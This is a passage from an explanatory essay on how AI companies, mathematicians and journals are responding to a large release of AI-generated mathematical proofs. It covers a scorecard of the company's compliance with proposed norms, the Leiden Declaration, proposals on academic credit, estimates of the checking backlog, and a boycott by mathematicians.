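| Stop testing advanced problems on unreleased models | Used such a model and plans to continue | Not met |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released them 15 days after announcing them | Met |
| Search the literature and credit earlier ideas | Cited earlier work, with gaps | Partly met |
| Write conventional, readable papers | Edited the zeta paper for readability, but left many others hard to follow | Partly met |
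| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository | Not met |
| Record changes and make papers citable | Kept old versions and gave citation details | Met |
| Name the model and publish the prompts | Withheld both | Not met |
| Summarise the reasoning for each result | Did so for 10 of 372 families | Partly met |
| State the time and cost for each result | Gave estimates, but no specific times for individual problems | Partly met |
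| Formalise as far as possible and state the status | Formalised about 42% of main results and labelled them | Partly met |
| Count comparable failures and explain the choice of problems | Gave the number of problems attempted | Partly met |
| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | Promised funding, with details to follow | Promised |

Some of these verdicts are debatable. "As far as possible" sets no minimum for formalisation, so OpenAI could argue that it met that request. Pasten thought the papers he looked at gave better credit than earlier ones, but Xie found rediscoveries without citation. The repository is also more useful than its ownership suggests, since Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that every manuscript comes with citation information, and International Business Times mentions an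 open-source licence.

The missing prompts are harder to excuse. Nearly all the results reportedly came from one agent responding to one prompt, according to Scientific American as cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. If so, publishing the prompts would have taken little effort. Engadget reports that Sutherland thinks people should treat the claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

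In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says it drew on AGMAI's advice and considers it important to keep evaluating internal models on mathematics so that it can develop tools for scientists faster. The Free Press Journal reports that the company expanded these tests after its models saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. OpenAI promised to add formalisations as it obtained them, look for a community-hosted repository, and improve citations and exposition in future releases. It also plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, and says it is working on releasing the model responsibly.

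In August, Willison noted that OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had spent money on without solving, so the October figure for attempts was an improvement. Formalisation declined from August, when all ten results had Lean proofs.

AGMAI had asked companies to release significant results as soon as possible and to avoid using them to promote their models. The release on 26 October was a setback, because OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof about a month before the manuscript came out.

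### What authors and journals are supposed to do

While AGMAI wrote for AI companies, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026, is aimed mainly at mathematicians, institutions and governments. It grew out of a meeting of about 60 researchers and policymakers at Leiden University in autumn 2025, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. Geo News' *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) reports that more than 150 professors back it. The International Mathematical Union has also endorsed it.

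The Leiden Declaration calls for researchers to disclose their use of AI and for journals to review all papers. It also calls for public funding and legal resources so that universities can keep up with companies. A summary by the London Mathematical Society, *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, adds that researchers should take responsibility for the correctness of their results. One of the values behind the declaration is that a proof gives people both certainty and understanding. By that standard, the Lean certificate for the Riemann hypothesis is incomplete because it provides certainty without understanding.

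In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman objects that the recommendations protect the culture of mathematics more than its values, and that mathematicians should instead change that culture by adopting new standards for publication, tenure and credit. The criticism is fair against attempts to keep every old habit, but less convincing against requiring disclosure and responsibility for errors, because readers need both no matter how a proof was produced.

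The preprint server arXiv adopted rules on the use of AI text generators in January 2023. Authors must report significant use of these tools, can't list an AI system as an author, and are each responsible for everything in the paper. The rules make clear who is responsible for a mistake, but readers still have to find it, and there is no limit in these rules on how many papers a person can post.

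By June, journal editors were complaining of a flood of plausible AI-generated papers that turned out to be wrong, according to a New York Times article that Simanaitis (2026) quotes. The Association for Human Mathematics also speaks of an explosion of papers with AI co-authors, according to La Nación's *Más de 800 matemáticos cuestionan a OpenAI*. Neither report gives a number. Reliable figures would be hard to collect because they depend on authors admitting how they wrote their papers, so better disclosure would also help show how large the problem is.

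Databases of open problems can record more than a journal's decision to accept or reject. Tao's wiki on Erdős problems, for example, separates new AI solutions from those with known predecessors. Someone must check each solution before it can be sorted, so the sorting makes the record more accurate but doesn't save the first reader any work.

### Credit for explaining a proof

None of these rules gives mathematicians much reason to spend months on a machine's proof. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October 2026 wanted to change that. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents their conclusions.

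They point out that for decades, hiring and promotion have depended mainly on who proved which theorems. If an AI system can produce the first proof with relatively little human work, they think that proof should count for less. They also want departments to give more credit for other work, such as simplifying an argument, formalising it, maintaining a shared library, asking a good new question, or turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics.

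Under such a system, Rubinstein's guide to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis could help someone get a job, even though it proves no new theorem. Independent partial progress on a problem that an AI system solved first could also help. The group also suggests changing citation practice so that a paper cites the most helpful account of a result it uses, which might be the third exposition rather than the original.

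The group also wants curated, connected repositories and accepts databases and interactive work as publications. Authors would remain responsible for their papers' claims even after a formal or AI-based check. This requirement would keep most of the October manuscripts out of ordinary publication until somebody understood them, which is consistent with AGMAI's separate rules for papers that nobody understands.

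These changes may take effect slowly. The group concedes that some of them will temporarily give faculty more work, since they would have to assess expositions and code as well as theorems.

### What would reduce the backlog?

A rule can reduce the backlog by cutting the number of claims that reach experts, making each check cheaper or adding reviewers.

AGMAI's request to stop testing advanced problems on internal models is the one most likely to reduce the number of claims, but OpenAI rejected it outright. A literature search can remove some claims, since nine of the 13 correct and relevant answers that Aletheia gave to Erdős problems turned out to be already known. It would remove fewer for famous problems, because experts usually know whether a solution exists. None of AGMAI's technical norms penalise wrong claims, whereas the third round of First Proof did. A points penalty would mean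 little outside a competition, but a repository could publish each contributor's rate of withdrawals.

Formalisation and better writing make each check faster, and formalisation can save a lot of time. Suppose that every family in the October release has one 100-page paper. At the June First Proof rate, each of the 216 unformalised families would take 12.5 days to check, or 2,700 days in total. If checking the formal statement takes one day for each of the other 156, the whole release would need 2,856 days of expert work. Formalising half of the unformalised families would reduce this by 43%, to 1,614 days.

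The value of better writing is harder to judge. It would have spared the referees undefined terms and pages of routine algebra. But a model that rewrites a proof can make a weak step sound more convincing, or change the argument so that it no longer matches the Lean code.

Counting failures helps readers judge how selective a release is and may influence what they read first, but neither this nor disclosing prompts and costs makes a proof shorter to read.

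Funding and academic credit could add reviewers. A workshop the size of June's First Proof meeting provides at most 60 person-days of work. The October release would need about 48 such workshops, or 27 after the extra formalisation, so the promised workshops could cover the most important results but not the whole release. Giving reviewers credit in hiring could attract far more people, but only once departments do so.

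### Objections

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI altogether (AHM, 2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote. It accused OpenAI of drawing legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring that group's central demand.

*'Mathematicians did not ask for this'*, in The Indian Express, reports that the association had 752 members shortly after the release. Membership later passed 1,000. *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* describes two main pledges. "Vegetarian" members don't work with AI companies or use chatbots to write papers, lecture notes or books. "Vegan" members avoid AI in all their research. Sam Raskin of Yale University, who took the first pledge, says he keeps hearing of leading mathematicians who are paid by Anthropic or OpenAI and don't necessarily disclose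 it. If he is right, readers can't tell whether an expert who praises a result has a financial interest, and disclosure rules should cover payments as well as prompts.

A commenter on Woit's post argued that OpenAI and Anthropic would lose only a modest amount of income from a boycott, even if every academic stopped using AI. Reputation may give mathematicians more leverage. Michael Harris, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration, told AFP that the main AI companies use mathematics to attract investment, and an announcement is less useful for that purpose if no respected mathematician will comment on it. Hairer argues for engagement, asking how mathematicians could complain about poor releases after refusing to say how to do better.

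The manuscripts are public, so people could still check them during a boycott. But OpenAI would lose outside help with citations and exposition, and readers would probably get worse papers.

Another objection is that every check before release delays correct results that people could use. The Hodge result that simplified Dongryul Kim's work apparently has no Lean proof, so he couldn't have used it if OpenAI had published only formalised results. Secrecy also wastes effort. In the 15 days between the September announcement and the release, anyone working on an open problem might have been repeating finished work.

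AGMAI's compromise lets companies release unformalised results as long as they label them. This seems right for results that experts can treat as conditional, but it leaves the checking to readers. Townsend suggested announcing the formalised results first, which would have reduced that burden and delayed only the unformalised ones.

The last objection is about people without access to strong models. The Indian Express reports that AGMAI warned that research on proprietary models could create a two-tier system, in which the companies outpace everyone else. Well-meant rules could widen the gap. If journals required a Lean proof with every paper, OpenAI could meet the requirement in hours, as it did for Navier–Stokes, while a mathematician working by hand might need a year. AGMAI avoids this by asking only the companies to formalise. The Harvard group wants mathematicians to keep ways of contributing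 that don't depend on AI, and Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics* reports that the Leiden authors want investment in public computing. More computing power would help people run the models available to them, but they still couldn't repeat OpenAI's October results, even with the prompts, while the model remains private.
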